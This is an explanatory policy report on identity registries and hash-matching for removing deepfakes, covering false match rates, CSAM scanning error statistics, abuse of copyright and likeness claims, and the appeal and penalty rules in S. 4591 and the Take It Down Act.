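The table below assumes that the platform uses the registry and that someone has already reported the original fake. "Partly caught" can mean anything from most clips to very few.

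| Case | List of known fakes | Identity registry |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | Caught | Partly caught, if the person has enrolled |
| Compressed or resized copy | Caught with a perceptual hash, missed with a cryptographic one | Partly caught, if the person has enrolled |
| Cropped copy or screenshot | Partly caught, depending on the fingerprint | Partly caught, if the person has enrolled |
| New fake that reuses reported footage | Partly caught | Partly caught, if the person has enrolled |
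| New fake made from scratch | Missed | Partly caught, if the person has enrolled |
| New fake of somebody who hasn't enrolled | Missed | Missed |
| Fake in an advert | Copies partly caught, if the platform checks adverts | Partly caught, if the platform checks adverts and the person has enrolled |
| Fake in a phone call or encrypted message | Missed | Missed |

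## How many innocent uploads would be caught?

Any setting that catches more fakes also catches more innocent uploads. Most published evidence on how often this happens comes from the search for child sexual abuse material, because the European Union required companies that scanned private messages for it to report their errors. The companies reported error rates from 0% to 20%, while German police find almost half of the reports they receive irrelevant. These figures measure different kinds of error, so they conflict less than they seem to.

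### False matches, wrong entries and wrongful removals

Suppose a platform uses both kinds of registry to protect the singer and blocks everything that matches. In one week it blocks three videos that it should have left alone:

- A baker uploads a cake tutorial, and the software matches her face to the singer's template. This is a false match, because the video has nothing to do with the singer.
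- A fan reposts a real interview that the singer's manager had reported as a deepfake. The software correctly recognises the reported file, but the file should never have been on the list. This is a wrong entry.
- A news programme shows the casino clip to warn viewers about it. The match is correct and so is the entry, but the programme had every right to show the clip. This is a wrongful removal. Blocking a licensed advert, a satirical sketch or the singer's own concert footage would be the same mistake.

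Better matching software reduces only false matches, while checking reports before adding them to the registry reduces wrong entries. Avoiding wrongful removals requires somebody who knows where the upload appears, who agreed to it and what it is for.

### What companies reported

From 2021, a temporary exception to EU privacy law let email and messaging services scan for child sexual abuse material, provided they published their error rates. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the 2023 and 2024 figures for Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo.

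Google's figures are the most informative. Its hash matching flagged 1,834 files in 2024, and human reviewers rejected ten of them, or 0.54%. In 2023 they rejected 18 of 1,576, or 1.14%. Precision was therefore about 99% in both years, and the apparent improvement could be chance, since it amounts to only eight files. The rejections include both false matches and correct matches to files that should not have been on the hash list, because reviewers reject an innocent picture in either case.

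Meta's ratio is lower still, at 0.12% for 2024, but it counts only the decisions that Meta reversed after a user appealed, so the true rate is probably higher. LinkedIn reported 0%, with no appeals and no reversals. It had identified only two images as abuse material among the more than 25 million images and videos it scanned in 2023, so very few of its flags could have been wrong. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, though it reversed decisions about 34 items.

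Yubo's rate, the share of grooming alerts (warnings that an adult may be winning a child's trust to abuse them) on which moderators took no action, was 20% in 2023 and 13% in 2024. These figures come from software that judges new pictures and conversations for signs of abuse or grooming, not from matching known files. Software that decides whether an unfamiliar video is a deepfake makes a similar judgement, so its errors will probably look more like Yubo's than Google's.

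Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for Germany's Pirate Party and a campaigner against message scanning, takes the Commission's report as an admission of failure. His *Chat control evaluation report* criticises the Commission's poor data and what he calls significant error rates. He is right that the data are poor. The companies used different methods, none used the standard reporting form, and the Commission itself says it can't definitively judge whether the scanning was proportionate. But "significant" describes the error rate of Yubo's software much better than that of Google's hash matching, and the Commission concludes that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm what the automated systems flag.

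Operators of a deepfake list shouldn't expect to match Google's 99%, even with the same software. Google's reviewers can usually recognise child abuse by looking at the picture, but a reviewer watching a convincing video of a singer endorsing a bank can't tell whether she signed a contract for it.

### One in 50 billion of what?

PhotoDNA has the best reported accuracy figure of any hash. The European Commission puts its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, citing co-developer Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress. The Commission doesn't specify whether this means 1 in 50 billion pictures or 1 in 50 billion comparisons between a picture and a list entry.

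Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023. Suppose it checked them all with PhotoDNA against a list of one million entries, a size chosen only for illustration. If the false-match rate applies to each picture, Microsoft would get about one false match every four years. If the rate applies to each comparison between a picture and a list entry, Microsoft would get up to 234,000 a year, about seven times the 32,000 items it identified as abuse material.

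A list of known fakes would also flag innocent uploads. For a registry of millions, Kazempourradi and colleagues would accept a false match rate of at most one in ten million comparisons. At that rate, a platform that compares ten million uploads a day with a million entries would get a million false matches daily, or one for every ten uploads. The platform would need a rate thousands of times lower before it could block uploads without checking them.

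Near-copies caused most of the false matches in that benchmark, so some uploaders would be wrongly flagged more often than others. A holiday video would rarely match a list of celebrity fakes, but someone who records interviews against the same studio backdrop as a listed clip might be wrongly flagged every week.

Precision figures need just as much care, because they depend on how much of the tested material should be flagged. According to the Commission, the US non-profit Thorn says it can set its software for spotting abuse images to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But 99% precision means one flag in 100 is wrong, while a 0.1% false positive rate means the software flags one innocent picture in 1,000. Both can be true only if abuse images make up at least one in eleven of the pictures tested.

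Abuse images are much rarer on a real service. Microsoft identified about one item in 370,000 as abuse material. At that rate, a million pictures would include about three abuse images, and software with a 0.1% false positive rate would also flag around 1,000 innocent pictures. More than 99% of its flags would be wrong, even though the software was the same.

The copy detector SSCD comes with a similar figure. Its developers recommend a threshold of 0.75 because it gave 90% precision on a standard test set, meaning about one match in ten was wrong. Aubin and colleagues used that threshold to remove 5.22 million images from a training dataset, where a wrong match loses them one picture out of 100 million. A platform that blocks people's uploads can tolerate fewer wrong matches.

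### What the police found

American companies report suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police forces abroad. The German interior ministry, federal police (BKA) and child abuse commissioner say the BKA received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). For 2023, a government answer published by the Bundestag (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports and the Commission lists 180,287 in total, so the share was just under half.

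The EU exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that the German police were still getting more than 500 reports a day, about half of them still irrelevant. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, said almost half were false reports that intrude on the intimate privacy of minors.

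Police officers do look through private material that turns out not to be evidence of a crime, and that is a real intrusion. But the police figures don't fully support the term "false reports". A report can be irrelevant in Germany even though the company's software correctly matched a file on its list. Many reports don't involve a list, including the roughly 106,000 grooming reports about the EU that NCMEC received in 2024. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives don't describe crimes under Swedish law, and that several may concern the same user.

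Counts of cases are an even worse measure of error, because officers may combine several reports into one case. BKA president Holger Münch said that the agency passed on 16,000 cases from its 205,000 reports, according to heise's *Sexual abuse*. More than half of those reports were relevant, but dividing cases by reports would suggest that 92% were useless.

| Figure | What it counts as an error | Out of |
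|---|---|---|
| Google, 0.54% | A hash match that a reviewer rejects | All its hash matches |
| Meta, 0.12% | A decision that Meta reverses after an appeal | Everything it acted on |
| LinkedIn, 0% | A restriction that LinkedIn reverses | Appeals, of which there were none |
| Yubo, 13% | A grooming alert on which moderators take no action | All such alerts |
| German police, 48% | A report that isn't relevant under German law | All reports from NCMEC |

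All five figures are for 2024. Only Google's reveals much about hash matching itself. The German figure best shows how often correctly matched uploads are lawful, which should happen more often with deepfakes. Countries disagree much more about political satire than about child abuse, so a list that platforms share worldwide would apply one country's judgement in others.

### Mistakes in the list

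In 2025 the BKA told the web host Flokinet that two videos on its servers were criminal child pornography and asked it to remove them urgently. One was a documentary clip of the composer Hans Zimmer at work, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. YouTube hosted both. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) found that the police had automatically collected links from criminal platforms they had seized and passed them on without checking what they led to. The BKA withdrew the request four days later, after a journalist asked about it.

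This case involved web links rather than hashes, but it shows how easily a wrong entry could arise. If the police had added the two videos to a shared list, every participating platform could have blocked them. A test of the software's matching accuracy would not have revealed the error, because the software would have matched the videos correctly.

Someone has to examine the files behind the codes to find wrong entries. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission that their analysts do some of this checking. NCMEC had an outside company, Concentrix, audit its list, and reported that the auditors confirmed 99.99% of the images and videos as child sexual abuse material under US law. If StopNCII's list of two million images were as accurate, it would contain about 200 wrong entries.

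Nobody can check whether an image belongs on StopNCII's list, because StopNCII doesn't have the pictures. Even with them, an auditor could confirm that someone is naked but not that she objects to people sharing the image. A list of ordinary deepfakes would be even harder to audit, because it would include realistic videos that somebody says are false, and the auditor would have to find out whether the events in them happened.

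The number of wrong entries is also a poor measure of the damage they do, which depends on how often people upload the listed files. Suppose 199 of those 200 are private photographs that nobody else would upload, and the last is a film poster showing an actor in his underwear, which fans post 5,000 times. The list is still 99.99% accurate, but the poster leads to 5,000 wrong matches.

Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) calls hash matching effective at finding copies, but that claim doesn't cover the innocent uploads it also catches. To deal with those, Ofcom's draft guidance asks platforms to have people review more matches when they set a loose threshold or use unverified codes, which would seem to include those from StopNCII. Platforms should also consider how a mistake could harm the uploader, such as through lost advertising income or account access. But they may review fewer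 matches if they have good reason to trust the system and reviewing would delay a takedown. This is sensible, though it gives a platform that is very confident in its own software a reason to check it less. Ofcom tries to counter that by asking for documented evidence of performance, and for more checking when results differ from what the platform expected.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash to compare photographs being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known child abuse images. So that a few false matches would do no harm, Apple's staff would be able to review an account only after about 30 matches. The company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

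Suppose one innocent photograph in a million matches by mistake, and someone has 10,000 photographs. The chance of at least one false match is about 1%. The chance of 30 is negligible if the errors are independent, which is why requiring a minimum number of matches helps. But the errors aren't independent when the photographs are 30 shots of the same scene, or 30 pictures that an attacker designed to match and sent to the victim.

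Within two weeks of the announcement, developers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and researchers had published two unrelated images with the same code. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks on NeuralHash that force such collisions with changes too slight for a viewer to notice. Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't the final one, and that its servers would check every match with a second hash that outsiders couldn't study. Privacy groups objected more broadly that governments could make Apple add other kinds of material to the list. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

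The 30-match rule doesn't help against deepfakes, because the singer wants the platform to act on a single casino clip. Apple's second hash is more promising. If two methods each wrongly matched one picture in a million and their errors were independent, both would wrongly match the same picture only once in a trillion. The errors of real hashes overlap, since both methods may wrongly match two portraits with the same layout, but a platform could still check each PDQ match against a very different fingerprint, with little extra computation, before blocking anything.

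### Searching ten million uploads for a million people

Comparisons multiply in the same way when the registry lists people. The following example uses invented figures and assumes one face per video.

If a platform has one million people enrolled and receives ten million uploads a day, it makes ten trillion comparisons a day. If it sets the threshold so that one in a billion comparisons between different people wrongly matches, it gets 10,000 false matches a day. If it also catches 4,000 fakes a day, then 4,000 of its 14,000 matches are correct, a precision of about 29%.

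A false match rate of one in a billion is strict. Researchers used clones to fool a voice check with a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. At that rate, this registry would match every upload to about 100 strangers.

False matches also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many face recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. In searches of US police photographs, black women had the highest rates. Some of the most accurate programs showed no such gap, so a platform can avoid much of the problem if it chooses and tests its software well. If its software does have such a gap, a group that makes 10% of the uploads and whose members are ten times as likely as other people to match a stranger would receive 53% of the false matches, or about 5,300 of the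 10,000 each day.

The example so far leaves out genuine footage of enrolled people, who appear in interviews, concert recordings, news reports and other people's holiday videos. The software is supposed to recognise them there too. Suppose it does so 180,000 times a day. The platform then has 194,000 matches a day, of which 4,000, or 2%, are fakes.

YouTube warns creators that its face search can also flag genuine footage. Its help page describes the search but no separate test of whether the footage is synthetic.

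A platform could add such a test. Suppose it runs every match through a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The detector flags:

- 3,600 of the 4,000 fakes;
- 200 of the 10,000 videos of unrelated people;
- 3,600 of the 180,000 genuine clips.

With the detector, 3,600 of the 7,400 flagged videos are fakes, which raises precision from 2% to about 49%. The detector misses 400 fakes a day, and about half of the videos it flags are still innocent.

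### Which number matters most

Companies that sell face recognition tend to advertise its false match rate, but that number hardly matters any more in this example. The table changes one figure at a time and holds the others constant.

| Change | Fakes flagged | Strangers flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 200 | 3,600 | 49% |
| Face matching makes a tenth as many false matches | 3,600 | 20 | 3,600 | 50% |
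| Face matching makes ten times as many false matches | 3,600 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 39% |
| The detector catches every fake | 4,000 | 200 | 3,600 | 51% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 3,600 | 20 | 360 | 90% |
| The detector wrongly flags 5.9% | 3,600 | 590 | 10,620 | 24% |
| There are ten times as many fakes | 36,000 | 200 | 3,600 | 90% |
| There are a tenth as many fakes | 360 | 200 | 3,600 | 9% |

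Cutting the detector's false alarms to a tenth raises precision from 49% to 90%, because the detector has to sort through 180,000 genuine clips to find 4,000 fakes. The same cut in the false match rate raises precision by only one percentage point, and the table overstates even that gain, because a stricter matching threshold would also miss some fakes.

The 5.9% figure comes from a real test of a narrower tool. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested TrustMark, a family of invisible watermarks, on images that carried no watermark. Its standard detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of them, depending on the version. At 15.3%, precision in the example would fall to 11%. The team's remedy is to look for one expected message instead of any message, but this works only when the platform knows which message a fake should carry, so it can't detect a scammer's unmarked clip.

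How common fakes are, which the platform can't control, matters as much as the detector's false alarms. The example assumes that the software catches one fake in every 2,500 uploads. If it caught them only as often as Microsoft found known abuse images, it would catch 27 a day, and fewer than 1% of the flagged videos would be fakes. The proportion may also change quickly, so a registry that performs well in the week a fake of a candidate goes viral could flag mostly genuine speeches a month later.

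Enrolment also affects the result. With 100 million people enrolled instead of one million, the platform would get a million false matches a day, and the detector would flag 20,000 of them. If nothing else changed, precision would drop to 13%. Genuine clips and fakes would increase too, but probably by much less than a hundredfold, because the people most often faked have the most reason to enrol early. Face matching would need to be about 100 times stricter to keep false matches at their previous level.

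All of these percentages are generous because they count every fake as a correct flag. YouTube has said that most of the matches its creators saw were fairly benign. If half of the 3,600 fakes in the example were parodies or adverts that the person had licensed, only 1,800 of the 7,400 flags (24%) would point to a video that should be removed. A perfect deepfake detector wouldn't help, because the parodies and licensed adverts are also fakes.

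Blocking every flagged video would remove 3,800 innocent ones a day, or about 1.4 million a year, even if every fake were harmful. The platform could still accurately report that 99.96% of its innocent uploads went through.

If the platform only alerted people and didn't use the detector, the average enrolled person would get about 71 matches a year, of which one or two would be fakes. With the detector, she would get about three alerts a year. A famous singer would get far more and would need staff to go through them. Someone who posts only the occasional video could check theirs in a few minutes.

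## Who can make a claim, and how claims are abused

Removal systems make accidental mistakes, but people also misuse them on purpose. Likeness registries are new, and no well-documented case of a false likeness claim seems to have surfaced by December 2026. Copyright systems have a longer record, and YouTube modelled likeness detection on one of them. False claimants have used those systems to collect other people's royalties, remove competitors and hide criticism. Identity checks would stop many of these claimants, who had no connection to the work they claimed, but not a real mayor who wants a lawful joke taken down.

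### Claiming other people's work

Jose Teran and Webster Batista ran one of the largest music-royalty frauds on record through Content ID. Their company, MediaMuv, claimed more than 50,000 songs it didn't own and collected the money from other people's uploads of them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for Arizona puts their takings at about $23.4 million in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023).

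MediaMuv had no Content ID access of its own. It worked through a company that YouTube trusted, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. TorrentFreak (2021) reported from the indictment that the pair behind it told both YouTube and an intermediary that they owned the music, and sometimes supported the claim with forged documents from artists. The scheme began in 2017 and ran until at least April 2021.

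The victims noticed the scam long before the authorities acted. An anonymous Twitter account started naming the two men in January 2018 and posted 342 tweets about them over nearly four years, according to Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists*. A grand jury indicted them in November 2021, after an investigation by the criminal branch of the US tax authority. Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46. Hundreds of artists came forward. The court awarded them $3.3 million, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about 14% of what the men took.

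Another fraud was meant to get web pages removed from search results, not to collect royalties. Two men in Vietnam used 65 Google accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). They seem to have been connected with websites selling printed T-shirts, and wanted Google to drop rival sellers from its search results. Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023) describes a notice in which they posed as Amazon. Google traced the notices and sued in November 2023. The men ignored the case, and a federal judge granted Google a default judgment in September 2024.

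In the most recent case, in October 2026, Media Nov Records used one automated claim to tell YouTube that it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. The company posts AI-generated videos and sells a tool that files takedowns automatically. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, points out that the recording was five years old and the company had existed for about one year. The dates don't prove fraud, since a new company can buy an old recording, but they were a good reason to ask for a contract.

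YouTube removed Shokin's video, put a strike (a formal mark against a channel) on the account and rejected two appeals. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email. Media Nov said the video had earned no revenue and received no views, but it had 125,000 views.

### Claims by the real owner

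In its dispute with Indian YouTubers, the news agency Asian News International (ANI) made copyright claims on footage it owned. YouTube closes a channel seven days after its third copyright strike in 90 days. In May 2025 The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet, reported that ANI used the threat of closure to sell YouTubers expensive licences. Contracts that ANI later gave a court showed charges of up to 4.5 million rupees a year.

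Several YouTubers then spoke out. One, Mohak Mangal, said ANI had filed eight complaints against him, two of which became strikes, and had asked for 500,000 rupees per complaint or a paid subscription. That comes to 4 million rupees, or about $47,000. ANI calls the extortion allegation false and has sued him for defamation (BestMediaInfo, *ANI drags YouTuber Mohak Mangal, Kamra, Zubair to court over extortion claim*). The Delhi High Court told him to remove defamatory parts of his video (Jayanti, 2025, *Delhi HC Orders Mohak To Remove Defamatory Statements against ANI*). The court had not settled the copyright question by October 2025, when it asked ANI and YouTube to respond to his request to restore ten videos.

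The YouTubers argue that Indian law lets them use short extracts to make something new, while ANI argues that they should pay for its work. Both sides may be sincere, but the strike rule gives ANI a strong advantage whoever is right, because a YouTuber who would probably win in court can lose the whole channel in a week.

YouTube's likeness claims carry no strikes, which removes most of an abusive claimant's leverage. Someone who files eight likeness claims can threaten eight videos but not the channel.

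S. 4591 wouldn't bring strikes back on video platforms, but its safe harbour requires cloud storage companies, web hosts and app stores to have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat violators, so a claimant could threaten someone's website or stored files. A claimant could also threaten to sue. At the bill's minimum of $5,000 per work, an individual found liable for eight videos would owe $40,000 plus the claimant's legal fees, which is close to the sum Mangal describes.

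Other claimants want to suppress material rather than make money from it. In its copyright transparency report, YouTube says that abuse sometimes comes from political actors trying to censor political speech, or from companies trying to stifle criticism of their products. It describes a "reputation manager", who files copyright requests to remove allegedly defamatory material, and a "backdater", who pretends to have published something first. Backdating works well against journalism. The claimant copies a critical article onto another website, gives the copy an earlier date and reports the original as the infringing version. In 2023, journalists working with the network Forbidden Stories found that the Spanish company Eliminalia had used false copyright complaints to hide articles about its clients.

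### What an identity check stops

YouTube's figures suggest that restricting access keeps most impostors out. In the second half of 2023, its reviewers judged that 6.17% of the videos reported through its public copyright form were targets of likely false ownership claims. The figure was 0.96% for the Copyright Match Tool and 0.00% for the Enterprise Webform, both of which YouTube restricts.

In 2025, YouTube again found that over 6% of the removal requests made through its public form were false, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders objected to a little over 267,000 of the removals made through the form, or 9.9%, which implies about 2.7 million removals. YouTube must therefore have caught at least 160,000 false requests that year.

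These rates include only the false claims that YouTube recognised, so claims like MediaMuv's would have been counted as valid. Abuse here also means only a false claim of ownership, so the rates exclude a company that uses its ownership of an advert to remove a critical review. When YouTube refuses such a request because of a copyright exception, it puts the request in a separate category, which made up 0.42% of videos reported through the public form and 0.06% through each restricted tool. The low abuse rate among approved claimants therefore shows that they mostly own what they claim, but it doesn't show whether they use their rights fairly.

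A claim to a face should be easier to check than a claim to a song. A platform can compare a claimant's face with the one he wants to protect, but his passport doesn't show whether he owns a song. The T-shirt sellers needed only 65 email accounts, whereas enrolling 65 celebrities with YouTube would have taken 65 convincing IDs and 65 matching selfie videos. A skilled fraudster might forge the IDs and deepfake the videos, but that is much more work than filling in a form.

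The check is less use against people who don't have to pretend to be anyone else.

| Claimant | Does an ID and selfie check stop the claim? | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger posing as the singer | Usually | A reviewer who notices the forgery |
| The singer's former manager, who still has access to her channel | No, because the manager doesn't have to take one | The singer removing the manager's access |
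| A company with a licence, objecting to a clip she approved | No, if it files through an approved account | Somebody reading the contracts |
| A tribute act who looks like her | No, because he enrols as himself | A reviewer, or the uploader's dispute |
| A mayor objecting to satire | No | A reviewer who applies the parody rule |

Under YouTube's channel rules, anyone the owner has made a manager or editor counts as an authorised representative and can report videos on behalf of an enrolled person without further verification. This is convenient for a singer with a busy team. But MediaMuv got in through a company that already had access, and since April YouTube has opened likeness detection to talent agencies and management companies. A fraudster working with an agency that has 500 clients, or an employee there with a grudge, could abuse the agency's access, because YouTube would have already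 verified the clients' faces.

Lookalikes can cause trouble without being dishonest. Suppose a singer's tribute act enrols his own face, and the software keeps showing him a realistic AI advert that the singer licensed. He may sincerely believe that the advert copies him. If YouTube's reviewers compare it with a still from his selfie video, the comparison will support his claim, so the uploader would have to show them the licence. The problem could be worse for voices, given how often Kato's software matched voice actors to enrolled strangers.

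Politicians are the hardest case, because a mayor is entitled to enrol and the software correctly matches a parody to the mayor's face. Whether the video stays up depends on how a reviewer applies YouTube's exception for parody and satire, as it would if the mayor had never enrolled. But the registry gives the mayor's staff a list, so they no longer have to search for unflattering videos.

Neither American measure requires even this much checking. A notice under S. 4591 must carry a signature and contact details, but the bill doesn't require platforms to verify who signed it. A platform that delays acting on a notice while it asks for a passport risks a court finding that it didn't act as soon as was feasible.

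### Penalties for a false notice

Copyright law tries to deter false claims by letting victims sue. Under section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a person who knowingly makes a false claim in a takedown notice owes the resulting losses, including legal costs. The law sets no minimum award, and removing an amateur's clip seldom causes a loss worth suing over. In a 2015 case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that an owner who honestly but wrongly concludes that a use isn't fair is not liable.

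Google, which has more legal resources than most uploaders, also got little from its lawsuit over the T-shirt notices. By the end it was seeking only an order to stop the notices, not money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

S. 4591 is tougher because it sets a minimum penalty of $25,000 and treats failing to consider the exceptions in good faith as lying. In the committee's text, which the U.S. Senate published in June, both provisions also apply to a sender's claims that the video is an unauthorised replica and that the sender has authority to act for the person. The uploader or the platform can sue for the penalty.

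The good-faith rule is close to what the appeals court required for copyright, but the minimum payment gives people a reason to enforce it. The payment would matter most to businesses that file notices by software, as Media Nov does, because 100 careless notices could cost $2.5 million. But the text doesn't clearly prevent a sender from listing several videos in one notice, so a notice against 50 lawful videos might cost no more than one against a single video.

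The bill is also unclear about whose legal fees can be recovered. It refers to the fees of the "recipient" of a false notice, but the notice goes to the platform. Suppose a comedian loses $2,000 in bookings and spends $60,000 on a lawsuit that he wins. If "recipient" includes him, he gets $62,000. If it doesn't, he gets $25,000 and loses $37,000 overall, so a lawyer might advise him not to sue.

The deterrent also depends on how many people sue. If one wronged uploader in 50 sued and won, a false notice would cost its sender about $500 on average. That is a lot for someone who sends thousands of notices, but very little for a candidate who wants one damaging parody offline before polling day. The Vietnamese defendants would pay nothing if they ignored the judgment, as they ignored the last case.

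S. 4591's oath requirement is weaker than copyright law's in one respect, because it applies only to agents. Everyone who sends a copyright notice must state under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner. Under S. 4591, the person depicted, an heir, a licensee who holds the right and a record label with an exclusive contract don't have to swear to anything. A stranger who falsely signs as the singer also avoids the oath, although the lie might still bring the $25,000 penalty.

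An uploader who disputes a removal has to swear to more than the person who requested it. The counter-notice must state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. A false counter-notice carries the same $25,000 penalty as a false notice, which is five times the minimum an individual owes for posting an unlawful replica. A comedian with a strong satire defence should be safe, because the penalty applies only to people who lie or don't consider whether the removal was a mistake. But a nervous comedian may see how much larger the penalty is and leave the video down.

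### False requests under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act has no penalty for false requests. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person shown didn't consent to its publication, and contact details. The Act doesn't require platforms to verify the claim or the identity of the person making it, and it gives the uploader no right to file a counter-notice.

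A platform risks a $53,088 penalty if it wrongly refuses a request, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes something lawful. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day enforcement began, calls the combination "a recipe for rampant abuse". EFF made a similar argument while Congress was debating the bill, and warned that people would use it against satire and journalism. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use it for himself, though he may have been joking.

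False claims are probably a greater risk for videos with real nudity than for ordinary satire. A moderator can see within seconds that a video of a clothed mayor isn't an intimate image, so a platform that removed it would be choosing not to check. But suppose a former partner wants to ruin an adult performer's income and sends requests in her name against videos that she published herself. The moderator sees the kind of picture the Act covers and has 48 hours to guess whether she agreed to its publication.

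An identity check would stop the former partner, but it would also put off many of the people the Act is meant to help. StopNCII doesn't ask for a name because a woman whose pictures are circulating may not want to send a company her passport. That anonymity also means StopNCII can't keep out a person who hashes somebody else's lawful picture. A penalty for knowingly false requests would be better, since honest victims wouldn't have to do anything extra. Congress left such a penalty out of the Act, though some of its members included one in S. 4591.

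Nobody outside the platforms knows how common such abuse is. Techdirt asks companies to count requests under the Act in their transparency reports, which would at least show how many they receive and refuse.

### Estates, licensees and the directory of the dead

S. 4591 lets any right holder complain, and defines a right holder as the person depicted or anyone who has acquired the power to authorise replicas, through a licence, an inheritance or some other way. A living person can't sell the right outright, and the committee's amended text adds that creditors can't take it through bankruptcy or a court order.

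Licences can still produce competing claims. Suppose the singer gives her label an exclusive ten-year licence to her cloned voice, then authorises a fan's AI duet. The label could plausibly send a notice against a video that she approved. Disputes can also arise after a licence ends, because the bill lets an authorised replica stay in use on the terms of the old licence. If a new licensee assumes an old advert is unauthorised, the platform has no way to know which contract governs it.

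Living people's contracts are private, and the bill creates a register only for the dead. The right to control replicas passes to a person's heirs for ten years after death. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they have made authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. The heirs must file a notice of each renewal with the Register of Copyrights, who keeps a public online directory.

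The committee made renewal much easier for musicians and actors. Under the amended text, a person's voice or likeness counts as in active use if a recording or film in which the person is recognisable is commercially available. If a singer dies in 2030 and her songs stay on sale, her heirs could file 12 renewals and keep control until 2100. The families of people who died at least ten years before the bill becomes law would have 90 days from its start date to register. Elvis Presley's heirs could qualify because his records are still on sale, and would keep the right until 2047.

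The directory would contain names and contact details but no faces or voices, so a platform couldn't compare uploads with it but could use it to check a claim. If somebody reports an AI video of a singer who died 30 years ago and the directory has no entry for her, the right has lapsed and the platform can leave the video up. If she died three years ago, a missing entry doesn't show that the right has lapsed, because registration is voluntary for the first ten years after death.

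An entry is weaker evidence than its official source suggests. To renew one, the filer must declare under penalty of perjury that authorised use has taken place, which is true of almost any singer whose records are still on sale. The bill doesn't require proof that the filer is the heir, though the Register could require it by regulation. MediaMuv's owners forged documents from living artists, who complained. A fraudster who registered the rights of a forgotten singer with no close family might go unchallenged for a long time. The $25,000 penalty would apply only to the false notices that followed, not to the filing.

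## Whether wrongful removals are reversed

Uploaders who contest a wrongful removal often get the video back if there is an appeals process and they complete it. The video's hash usually stays in the registry, so the next person to post the same video may have to appeal too.

A comedian might make an AI video in which a singer who recently advertised a bank sings about its overdraft charges. If the video is lawful satire and the platform removes it anyway, his chances of getting it restored depend mostly on which rule the platform applied.

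### A likeness claim on YouTube

If the singer's manager files a likeness claim, YouTube can block the video. It emails the comedian, who can accept the claim or dispute it as parody. PPC Land reports that since its August changes, YouTube also shows him who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. But YouTube promises in its privacy guidelines not to give an uploader the complainant's name or contact details, so it's unclear how much he would learn about someone less famous than the singer.

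YouTube may give an uploader time to trim or blur a video before it rules on a privacy complaint. Trimming or blurring doesn't help the comedian, whose joke depends on showing the singer's face. YouTube makes the final decision, and it didn't say in its August announcement how long a dispute takes, whether a person reviews every one, or how many succeed. According to PPC Land, creators complained in November 2025 that YouTube rejected appeals within minutes.

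The guidelines also warn uploaders not to post another version featuring the same people after a removal, and say that YouTube suspends accounts that violate people's privacy. A likeness claim does not result in a strike, but the comedian would still risk suspension by posting a re-edited version.

If the uploader wins his dispute, YouTube has no wrong registry entry to correct, because the entry is the singer's own face. When a fan reposts the video, it will match her face again, and her manager can file another claim.

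### A Content ID claim

If the parody also copies music from the advert, the singer's label could claim the video through Content ID. If the comedian disputed the claim, the label, not YouTube, would judge the dispute. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a formal copyright removal request. If the claimant doesn't respond, the claim expires.

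An uploader can appeal a reinstated claim. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, the claimant then has seven days to respond. An uploader whose video is blocked can appeal without disputing the claim first, and some uploaders must verify their account before appealing. To keep the video down after an appeal, the claimant must file a removal request. A valid request puts a copyright strike on the channel. If the uploader responds with a counter-notice, the claimant has to sue to keep the video down.

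YouTube says it leaves these decisions to claimants because it can't know who has a licence or what counts as fair use. But when the claim is about a face, YouTube itself decides whether the video is parody. A comedian who mocks an artist is better off if YouTube's reviewers make that decision rather than the artist's label.

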